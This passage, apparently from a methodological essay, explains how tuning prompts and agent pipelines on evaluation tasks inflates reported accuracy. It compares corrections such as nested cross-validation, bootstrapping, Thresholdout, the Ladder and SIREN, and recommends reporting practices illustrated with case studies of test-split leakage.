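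In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) later defended "flat" cross-validation for the narrower purpose of choosing a classifier. Flat cross-validation tunes and scores on the same folds, and it takes less computation than nested cross-validation. Wainer and Cawley compared the two methods using 12 kinds of classifier on 115 datasets. Each time, they let both methods choose a classifier using half of a dataset, then measured the accuracy of the two choices on the other half.

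The methods chose the same classifier 62% of the time, compared with 8% for random picks. Agreement rose to 71% when the choice was limited to the three strongest kinds of classifier. When the methods chose differently, the difference in accuracy was usually smaller than the error of the nested estimate. The extra computation therefore had almost no benefit for someone who just wants a good classifier.

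This argument is convincing for choosing among candidates, but it does not extend to the reported accuracy. A bias shared by all the candidates cancels when the developer compares them but remains in full in the published number. If two optimisers produce prompts with true accuracies of 70% and 66%, and both scores are 8 points too high, the developer sees 78% and 74%, picks the better prompt, and reports its accuracy as 78% instead of 70%. Wainer and Cawley themselves describe the flat estimate as biased.

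Their results also suggest that the bias can reorder the candidates. Gradient boosting, which had one more setting to tune than its two closest rivals, ranked first by the flat scores and third by the nested ones. They limit their advice to classifiers with few settings (theirs had one to three), and it does not extend to researchers who want to show that one algorithm beats another. A prompt of several hundred words, or a controller of several hundred lines, has far more room to adapt to its tuning tasks than a classifier with three settings.

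### Bootstrapping stored results

A cheaper correction reuses results that the developer already has. Tsamardinos and colleagues store every candidate's result on every task in a table and repeat only the final choice, many times, on resampled tasks. In this invented table, 1 means that the prompt solved the task:

| Prompt | Task 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
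| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6/8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5/8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5/8 |

A developer who picked the best prompt would report 75% for A. To correct this figure, the developer draws eight tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. The prompt with the highest score on the drawn tasks wins, and its score on the tasks left out goes into the average. Three such draws might look like this:

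| Tasks drawn | Winner | Score on drawn tasks | Tasks left out | Winner's score on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 7, 7, 8 | B | 7/8 | 1, 3, 6 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 8 | A | 8/8 | 4, 7 | 0/2 |
| 1, 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8 | A | 6/8 | 2, 3 | 2/2 |

With so few tasks, the results vary a lot from draw to draw, so Tsamardinos and colleagues average over 1,000 draws. On larger tables, each draw leaves out about 37% of the tasks.

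The left-out tasks did not affect which prompt that draw selected, so selection luck cannot raise the winner's score on them. Each draw also keeps a task's results for all the prompts together, which preserves the correlations between prompts, so the developer does not need to estimate an effective number of candidates.

The corrected figure tends to be slightly low. Each draw repeats some tasks, so its ranking of the prompts is about as noisy as a ranking from half the number of tasks, and the best prompt comes first less often than it does in the full table. For the two prompts with accuracies of 74% and 66%, scored on 25 tasks with independent errors, the expected corrected score is 71.4%, while the true average accuracy of the prompt selected using 25 tasks is 71.9%.

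In simulations with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 candidates, Tsamardinos and colleagues found that the best candidate's uncorrected score was up to 17 points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap required no new training, and its estimates were lower than those from nested cross-validation by 1.3 points on average. The largest difference was 3.4 points, with 20 examples.

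An earlier shortcut by Tibshirani and Tibshirani also needs no new training, but it fails on small folds. In each fold, it subtracts the lowest error of any candidate from the overall winner's error. It then adds the average difference to the winner's overall error rate. If each fold contains one task, some candidate will usually have solved it, so the method roughly doubles the winner's error rate, for example from 70% to 140%.

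The bootstrap requires out-of-sample results, meaning that nobody used a task to write the candidate scored on it. Prompt tuning easily breaks this condition. For example, if a prompt contains the answers to all 75 tasks in the table, it wins every draw with 100% and also scores 100% on the tasks left out. The correction is then zero, because the bootstrap repeats only the choice among finished prompts and not the process of writing them.

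A developer can come closer to meeting the condition by storing results only for gate tasks, whose failures the optimiser never reads. Even then, later candidates include earlier edits that were accepted by luck. In the example of the ten useless edits, the final version would win most bootstrap draws, and its lucky edits would also inflate its score on the left-out tasks. The bootstrap would therefore leave most of the 10-point excess.

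### Hiding the holdout's scores

Thresholdout and the Ladder address the problem earlier, by restricting what the developer learns while tuning. Both need a program or a colleague to keep a set of tasks hidden from the developer.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* introduces Thresholdout, a method for reusing a holdout set. It uses a visible set of tasks, which the developer can study freely, and a hidden set. Thresholdout compares each candidate's scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, with some random noise added, it releases the visible score, and the developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If they differ by more, it releases the hidden score with noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. With enough tasks, the released scores stay close to the true accuracies for a very large number of candidates, as long as large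 differences do not use up the budget.

Thresholdout fails on small sets because its threshold has to be wider than ordinary sampling noise. With 50 visible and 50 hidden tasks, the difference between the two scores of an untuned prompt at 70% accuracy has a standard error of 9.2 points, so the threshold must be about 18 points to keep false alarms rare. If a prompt's visible score is 10 points too high, the difference will stay below that threshold about four times in five, and Thresholdout will return the inflated score. With 500 tasks in each set, the threshold could fall to about 6 points, which would catch most 10-point errors.

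The Ladder, from Blum and Hardt, releases even less information. It releases a new score only when a candidate beats the best score so far by more than a fixed step, $\eta$, and it rounds that score to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a step of 10 points, the released score can rise only about ten times, however many candidates the developer submits. The usual guarantee weakens under adaptive reuse because many score histories are possible, and the Ladder greatly reduces that number.

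Blum and Hardt prove that, after $t$ candidates on $n$ tasks, the announced score differs from the best true accuracy so far by more than $\varepsilon + \eta$ with probability at most

$$\exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}+2\right)\ln\tfrac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

The guarantee covers only the best score, not the score of every candidate. It is also extremely loose on small sets. For 20 candidates and 100 tasks, the step that gives the tightest bound is about 20 points, and the bound on the error is then 68 points at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10 points would take about 28,000 tasks. For 20 prompts fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 18 points on the same 100 tasks. The first bound is looser because it holds however the developer responds to the scores.

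Actual performance can be much better than the guarantee. Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed step, which reports a score only if the gain exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. Under their random-guess attack, its error was no larger than picking the best of the guesses would produce. When they ran the submissions from their Kaggle competition through it, the final ranking hardly changed.

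That rule is useful on a gate even with few tasks. If an edit changes the result on 4 of 75 tasks, one standard error is two tasks, so the rule accepts the edit only if its net gain is more than two tasks. In the session of ten useless edits, this removed about two thirds of the inflation due to luck. The announced score still should not go into a report, because the Ladder only slows the growth of the bias, and its best score still comes from the tasks that selected the winner.

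Neither method works if the developer can read the hidden failures. Opening several accounts also weakens the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of samples a leaderboard with $M$ accounts needs for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $M/\varepsilon^3$, apart from logarithmic factors. So if five developers each have their own Ladder on the same hidden tasks and share what they learn, they need about five times as many tasks as one developer for the same error.

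### How SIREN works

SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026 and revised in November, begins after tuning has ended. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and takes a pool of tasks that the tuner never used. The pool then serves both to choose among the candidates and to measure the result:

1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights.
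3. Score every candidate on the second half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

If $s_k$ is the score of candidate $k$ on the first half, its weight is

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_\ell e^{s_\ell/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the top scorer. It has nothing to do with the temperature of the language model.

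For the confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each task contributed to the final average. A task contributes through its scores when it is in the second half of a split, and through the weights it helped to set in other splits. SIREN then multiplies each task's contribution by a random number and adds up the results. It repeats this 2,000 times, without rerunning the tuner, to estimate how much the average would vary with a different pool of tasks.

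Smooth weights make this calculation reliable. If the rule picked the top scorer, a change in one task could switch the winner, and the interval would not account for that variation. In simulations with two candidates of nearly equal quality, 95% intervals for the top-scorer rule contained the right value as little as 89.8% of the time. With smooth weights at $\tau = 0.1$, the intervals contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

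The simulations also test the bias fairly by making all candidates equally good, so that every rule has the same target however it weights them. With 500 tasks, the best score was 1.5 points too high for 3 candidates and 4.0 points too high for 50, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.3 points of the truth. When one team tried 50 candidates and another tried 3 of the same quality, the team with 50 had the higher best score 94% of the time.

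### What the MMLU-Pro comparison measured

Zhang and colleagues then applied SIREN to real tuning runs on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They used 11 open-weight models, four token budgets, and two tuners: random search and DSPy, a toolkit that optimises prompts and programs. This gave 176 combinations, 44 for each pairing of subject and tuner. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between the paper's reference value and the tuned score reported in each of three ways.

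| Subject and tuner | Winner's score on the whole pool | Top scorer on one half, scored on the other, ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The comparison that makes the winner's score look biased and SIREN almost perfect uses SIREN's own weighting rule to compute the reference value, averaging over 100,000 random splits of the same stored results. SIREN approximates that value with ten splits, so a large disagreement between the two would be surprising.

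The weighting rule also differs greatly from what a developer does, since a developer would deploy the candidate with the highest score. In these experiments $\tau$ was 1, and accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are almost equal. Two candidates that score 0.30 and 0.40 get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%, and their weighted average is 35.2%. With nine candidates at 0.30 and one at 0.40, the best gets a weight of only 11%, and the reference is 31.1%. Even if the 40% were exactly right, the comparison would show a bias of 8.9 points.

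Something close to this happened in the mathematics runs. With random search and the smallest budget, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.5% with its default prompt, and the reference for the tuned version was 21.3%. The best candidate scored 32.4%. Choosing the top scorer on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other half gave 32.3% over ten splits, so the best candidate was about as good as the default. The reference was 11 points lower because the shortlist included much worse prompts that the developer would have discarded.

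The middle column of the table helps separate luck from real advantage. Its winners are chosen as a developer would choose them but scored only on tasks that were not used to choose them, so the column should show their real advantage over the shortlist without the luck. Subtracting it from the first column leaves 0.81, 0.76, 0.73 and 0.93 points as estimates of luck. On average, about 0.8 of the 1.85 points of apparent bias is luck, and the rest is mostly real advantage. The estimate for luck may be slightly high, because a winner chosen on half of the pool is a little worse than one chosen on all of it.

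Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison mixes the two effects, and in an appendix they compare each method with its own target. There, the winner's score was too high by 0.22 points on average, while SIREN was too low by 0.05, with a typical error of 0.24 points. Both methods were right about whether tuning beat the default in 165 of 176 cases. The winner's score had been right in only 109 cases when judged against the common reference.

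This comparison is fairer, but it probably overstates the winner's accuracy. The appendix treats the observed table of results as the whole population of questions. It redraws questions from the table, picks the winner on each redraw, and takes that winner's score on the full table as its true accuracy, so any luck in the full table counts as real ability. The 0.22 points measure only how much worse the redrawn winners are than the table's best candidate. The rough figure of 0.8 points is a better estimate of the luck, although it too comes from published averages rather than new questions.

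Two smaller experiments used law questions that were not used in tuning. In the first, nested cross-validation with 20 complete tuning runs estimated the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's selected prompts at 32.4%, and SIREN's figure was 32.7%. The second repeated the tuning on five different development samples. SIREN's figure from one fixed run was 35.0%, and the selected prompts from all the runs averaged 35.2%. The tuner had only 18 fixed configurations, and the interval for the closest comparison of targets ran from about −3 to +2 points. The two targets can evidently be close when the candidates are similar, but they can also be far apart, as they were for random search on mathematics.

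A developer who plans to deploy the top scorer could lower the temperature. At $\tau = 0.01$, a candidate that scores 0.40 gets practically all the weight against one that scores 0.30. The estimate then applies to something close to picking the top scorer, but the interval may be somewhat too short when candidates are nearly tied. It is simpler still to use repeated splits and pick the top scorer in each. An interval that contains the true value 90% of the time instead of 95% seems a smaller problem than an accurate interval for a selection rule the developer won't use.

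### Which method suits which developer

None of these methods lets a developer read the failures on all 100 tasks and then get a fair accuracy estimate from the same tasks. A developer who tunes by hand can use 50 tasks without looking at the other 50. If one version is clearly the one to deploy, running it on the unused 50 gives an unbiased score. If three or four versions are still candidates, the developer can repeatedly split those 50, each time choosing a version on one part and measuring its accuracy on the other. For an automatic optimiser that takes little compute, nested cross-validation makes better use of the tasks, as long as the developer reports the result as the accuracy of the tuning procedure.

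| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | What it estimates | Fit for manual tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation | an optimiser that can start afresh in every fold | one tuning run per fold | average accuracy of the prompts the procedure produces | poor, unless a different person tunes in each fold |
| Bootstrap of stored results | every candidate's result on every task, with no candidate written from those tasks | almost none | accuracy of the candidate that the scores select, slightly low | limited, because edits usually respond to the same tasks |
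| Thresholdout | a visible and a hidden set, each with at least several hundred tasks | a program or person to guard the hidden set | accuracy of each candidate, within a tolerance | possible if the developer never sees hidden failures |
| Ladder | a hidden set, with tens of thousands of tasks for a useful guarantee | the same | best accuracy so far | useful as a rule for accepting edits, not for the reported score |
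| Repeated splits, top scorer | a frozen shortlist and a pool of unused tasks | one run of each shortlisted candidate on the pool | accuracy of the candidate that half of the pool selects | good |
| SIREN at $\tau = 1$ | the same | the same | accuracy of a nearly random pick from the shortlist | good in practice, but few developers deploy such a pick |

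## What a report should state

A fair estimate is useful to readers only if they can recognise it. An accuracy of 76% could be a holdout score, the best of fifty scores on a tuned split, or an average of the two, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone. A report that follows the eight rules below gives them the information they need to tell.

| Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Make the holdout score the headline | Readers quote a figure that includes selection luck and edits written for particular tasks |
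| Show pilot scores separately, labelled as tuned | Readers take a tuned score for accuracy on new tasks |
| State how many candidates the developer scored, and how often on each split | The best of fifty versions looks as trustworthy as the better of two |
| Name the version behind every number | An average mixes several pipelines and describes none of them |
| Give the holdout's size and a confidence interval | Readers take a difference of one or two tasks for an improvement |
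| Measure the untuned baseline on the holdout before tuning | The developer picks a weak baseline afterwards, or compares scores from easier and harder tasks |
| Fix the rule for adopting a new version in advance | The developer picks whichever rule favours the new version |
| Report failed and abandoned runs | The published result is the luckiest of several attempts |

If the developer measures the baseline early and reads its failures on the holdout, those failures may shape the first edits. To prevent this, a script can run the baseline and store the results unopened until the end. If the provider updates the model in the meantime, the developer should run the baseline again alongside the final version.

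Abandoned runs can inflate the reported accuracy even when every holdout is clean. If a developer builds three pipelines, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on its own fresh 25-task holdout, each score is unbiased, but the best of the three is on average nearly 8 points above the true accuracy.

Software can record versions automatically. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a paper on how language models describe themselves, every result file records the exact model and its reasoning setting, and the scorer skips any prediction whose record does not match. A pipeline developer could store the prompt and controller versions the same way.

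Some of these disclosures take only a line. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on configuring software environments, states that all seven models used one fixed prompt and tool loop with no tuning per model. This rules out extra tuning for a favoured model, but someone could still have tuned the shared prompt on the same 136 tasks. The paper also reports that its scorer excludes runs that crashed because of the harness or the model provider, and that an agent's whole evaluation is invalid if these exceed 10%.

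### Which standards ask for this

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) contains the checklist closest to what this problem requires, drawn from a review of 52 papers on evaluation practice. Evaluators using it explain how and why they separated pilot, tuning, evaluation and holdout tasks, what rules govern revisions after pilot feedback, and how they protect and refresh the holdout over time. It also includes questions about multiple comparisons, departures from the plan, and unreported evaluations. Its main omission is a count of the candidates scored. The question on multiple comparisons comes close, but a developer could answer it without giving a number.

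The public database that Reuel and colleagues built alongside the checklist covers much less. They left pilot runs and advance commitments to separate preregistration documents, because they expected evaluators to leave a field blank if no published record existed for it. The database has a field for a link to such a document, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. This may be partly because the database collects most of its contents automatically from existing sources. Its records of individual runs can label a dataset as train, validation or test, but a "test" label doesn't show whether someone used the test scores to choose a version. An optional list of task identifiers would be more useful, because readers could compare the tasks used for tuning with the held-out ones.

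In the database, 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run, such as the temperature. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries included none of these settings, while the outside parties' entries included an average of 16.6% of them. Developers who omit these settings are unlikely to report how many prompts they tried.

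NAAIMES, a network of government evaluation bodies from ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, has published guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators who refine a prompt over several runs to record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. Such a log would contain the number of versions and the scores of the discarded ones, which is more than the checklist requires. The guidance also warns that trying to get the best performance from a model can lead to overfitting. It leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, including a voluntary US draft that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced in January 2026.

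*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a minimum reporting standard for agents with six items: the model and its settings, the harness, the environment, outcomes at several levels of verification, repeated trials with their costs, and records of the agent's actions. None of these items covers which tasks the developer used to tune the harness, so a report could meet the standard and still average scores from those tasks with scores from the others.

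### Five phrases from the test split

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes an agent that answers business questions from a database. When a question is ambiguous, the agent should ask what the user means. For example, "customers" might mean everyone who registered or only those who bought something. The agent recognises ambiguous questions partly from a handwritten list of phrases.

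Lee had divided 400 tasks into 240 for development, 80 for validation and 80 for testing. Before the test run, Lee noticed that five phrases on the list matched the 16 ambiguous test questions but no development or validation questions, so the phrases could only have come from the test split.

Lee deleted the phrases before running any model on the test tasks, and confirmed that the list gave identical results on the other 320 tasks. The agent then solved 43 of the 80 test tasks (54%), including 4 of the 16 ambiguous ones. If the phrases had stayed and the agent had solved all 16, its total would have been 55 (69%), so the leak could have raised measured accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

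Deleting the phrases did not restore a clean holdout, because knowledge of the test questions may also have affected other decisions about the agent's design that nobody can now undo. Lee therefore calls the result "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure", which seems right. It is better evidence than a tuned score, because Lee did not choose a version by its test score, but weaker evidence than a score on tasks that nobody had seen.

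The paper also states that Lee used the validation split six times during development and once more to set a threshold. The agent solved 74% of the validation tasks, 20 points more than on the test split. Reuse may not explain the whole drop, because a larger model with a plain prompt fell by 17.5 points between the same two splits, which suggests that the test tasks were harder. But another baseline, a small model with worked examples in its prompt, fell by less than 4 points, so the effect of reuse is unclear. Readers can see this only because Lee published the baselines' scores on both splits.

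Lee also had to explain the size of the holdout. The agent beat the larger model by 23.7 points, with a 95% interval from 11.2 to 37.5 points if the 80 tasks are independent. But the tasks came from only ten templates, and when Lee resampled whole templates, the interval ran from −12.5 to 56.2. Lee kept the first interval as the official one because the plan had specified it, and printed the second beside it. Lee claims only that the agent is better, not by how much. Even that is a little too strong given the second interval, which includes zero, although ten templates are too few to make that interval reliable either.

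### A rule chosen after a tie

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) tested whether several narrow agents handle a value-added-tax decision better than one. Each set-up ran five times on 40 invented cases. The two-agent and three-agent set-ups tied at 83.0%, while a single agent without a coordinator got 75.5%.

The versions with several agents also used more tokens, so Santos planned two comparisons in which the single agent had a similar token budget. One was against the two-agent version, which was named in advance. The other was against whichever version scored best, but the plan had no rule for ties. When there was a tie, Santos chose the three-agent version because it used fewer tokens, and states that this rule was added after the tie.

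The choice made almost no difference. The single agent ended up with the same prompt in both comparisons and scored 76.5% and 76.0%. Santos had labelled the second comparison in advance as a sensitivity check rather than a main test. Still, ties are common on small sets, and a plan can include a short rule for them, such as "if tied, keep the cheaper version".

In the main comparison, the single agent with the larger budget scored 6.5 points below the two-agent version, with an interval from −16.5 to +2.5 points. Santos had decided beforehand to report, in that case, that the two-agent version's lead could be due to its larger token budget. Santos did so and called the finding inconclusive, not evidence that the two are equal. Santos suggests about 90 cases for a follow-up, which is enough for the larger effects in the study. But the average difference in this comparison was only 0.20 of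 the standard deviation of the per-case differences, so an 80% chance of detecting it would take 7.85/0.20² ≈ 196 cases.

Santos also reports three faults in the test software. One of them kept invoice amounts from a worker that needed them, which made the two-agent version fail on some cases. Santos fixed it, repeated the whole main experiment and archived the old runs. If failures on the 40 cases exposed the fault, as the rerun suggests, then strictly speaking those cases became a pilot split. The bias is probably small, because any case with an amount to calculate needs that information. The disclosure still matters because the two-agent version tied for first place after the fix.

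### Once the holdout has been scored

A holdout score remains a fair estimate for the version that was scored, whatever the developer does next. In the running example, version 4 solved 17 of the 25 tasks in split D. If the developer changes the pipeline because of that result, D becomes a pilot split, and the developer needs fresh tasks to measure version 5 fairly.

This is true even if the developer saw only the total on D. A developer who goes back to splits A, B and C for another round whenever that total is disappointing is using D to decide when to stop.

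After the test run, Lee found that the threshold chosen on the validation split made the agent decline too many questions. The agent solved 54% of the test tasks with the component that used this threshold and 56% without it. Lee calls the test split "now spent" and did not adjust the threshold. Making the 56% version the headline result would also have been a selection on the test split, though a small one.

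A developer with no fresh tasks can still deploy version 5. The developer can report version 4's holdout score and say that nobody has measured version 5 on unseen tasks. The 25 tasks in D are still useful for finding and fixing failures.

Some holdouts have been touched before the final evaluation but not used to choose a model. *Strangers to Themselves* notes in a footnote that an earlier pilot had run scripts on one of its evaluations, but that "no selection used them, but the eval is not virgin". Abouzahra also had no untouched test set, but did not choose any model by its score on the reported splits. The report should state who saw which data, and when, so that readers can decide how much to discount the score.

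### What careful reporting costs

The honest headline is noisier, and in the running example 68% from 25 tasks looks poor beside a competitor's 76 ± 2.8%.

Careful developers will often lose such comparisons. Suppose two teams have pipelines with the same true accuracy of 70%. One publishes a score from a 25-task holdout, and the other publishes a pooled average over 100 tasks whose expected value is 6 points too high. The second team's figure will be higher about seven times in ten. Even if the first team's pipeline is truly 3 points better, it will appear worse about 60% of the time.

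Publishing the tuned scores as well reduces this disadvantage, because readers can then compare one team's pooled figure with the other's. It won't help in a ranking that takes a single number from each team, so the organisers of such a ranking have to score every entry on tasks that no team has seen.

Readers also cannot verify most of these disclosures. Lee published the raw outputs and digital fingerprints of the agent's files, recorded before the test. Anyone can recalculate the scores and check that the files did not change afterwards. But fingerprints cannot prove that a developer had not read the test questions months earlier. Lee found the five phrases only while looking into disagreements between two rounds of labelling. A developer with the same leak who never looked would have had nothing to disclose, and their paper would have looked cleaner. A paper without disclosures is therefore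 only weak evidence of a clean test, and if readers penalise developers for reporting leaks, others have a reason to stay silent.

An outside body that keeps the tasks secret would solve much of this, but few developers have access to one. NIST's programme of tests on hidden data will start with large models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS, so it won't help a team tuning a refund agent. Independent checks of any kind are rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database. A simpler arrangement is for a colleague to keep the holdout, run versions on request and log every request. Outsiders would still have to trust the company, but the count of holdout uses would come from the log instead of the developer's memory.

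### The running example, rewritten

The original report of the invented project was a single sentence: "The pipeline solves 76 ± 2.8% of tasks, averaged over four splits." An honest version needs some details that the log of scores left out. Suppose the developer scored 13 versions in all, and a script ran version 1 on split D before tuning and kept the results sealed. The report could then read:

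> Version 4 of the pipeline solved 17 of 25 held-out tasks (68%, 95% interval 48% to 83%). The untuned version 1 solved 15 of the same tasks (60%). Version 4 solved four tasks that version 1 failed and failed two that version 1 solved, so the 8-point gain could easily be due to chance. Before tuning, the team decided to adopt the final version if it solved more held-out tasks than version 1. The team wrote 12 new versions and scored them on the other 75 tasks, but abandoned one version because it kept running out of time. Scores on those 75 tasks probably overestimate accuracy on new tasks. Nobody on the team saw the held-out tasks or any results on them until version 4 was final.

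| Split (25 tasks each) | Use | Version | Tasks solved | Versions scored on this split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | holdout | 4 | 17 (68%) | 2, including the baseline |
| D | holdout | 1, untuned baseline | 15 (60%) | |
| A | tuned | 2 | 20 (80%) | 6 |
| B | tuned | 3 | 20 (80%) | 5 |
| C | tuned | 4 | 19 (76%) | 4 |

The adoption rule in this example is lenient, because a one-task lead would have been enough. If two equally good versions differed on six tasks, the split would be four to two or more uneven about 69% of the time. A team that wanted stronger evidence before replacing version 1 would need a stricter rule and a larger holdout. But readers can see how weak the rule is and judge the decision accordingly.

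The report could also include the average first-look score of versions 2, 3 and 4, labelled as an average over three versions, if the developer had planned in advance to report it. This average is also 68%, with a narrower interval of 57% to 77%.
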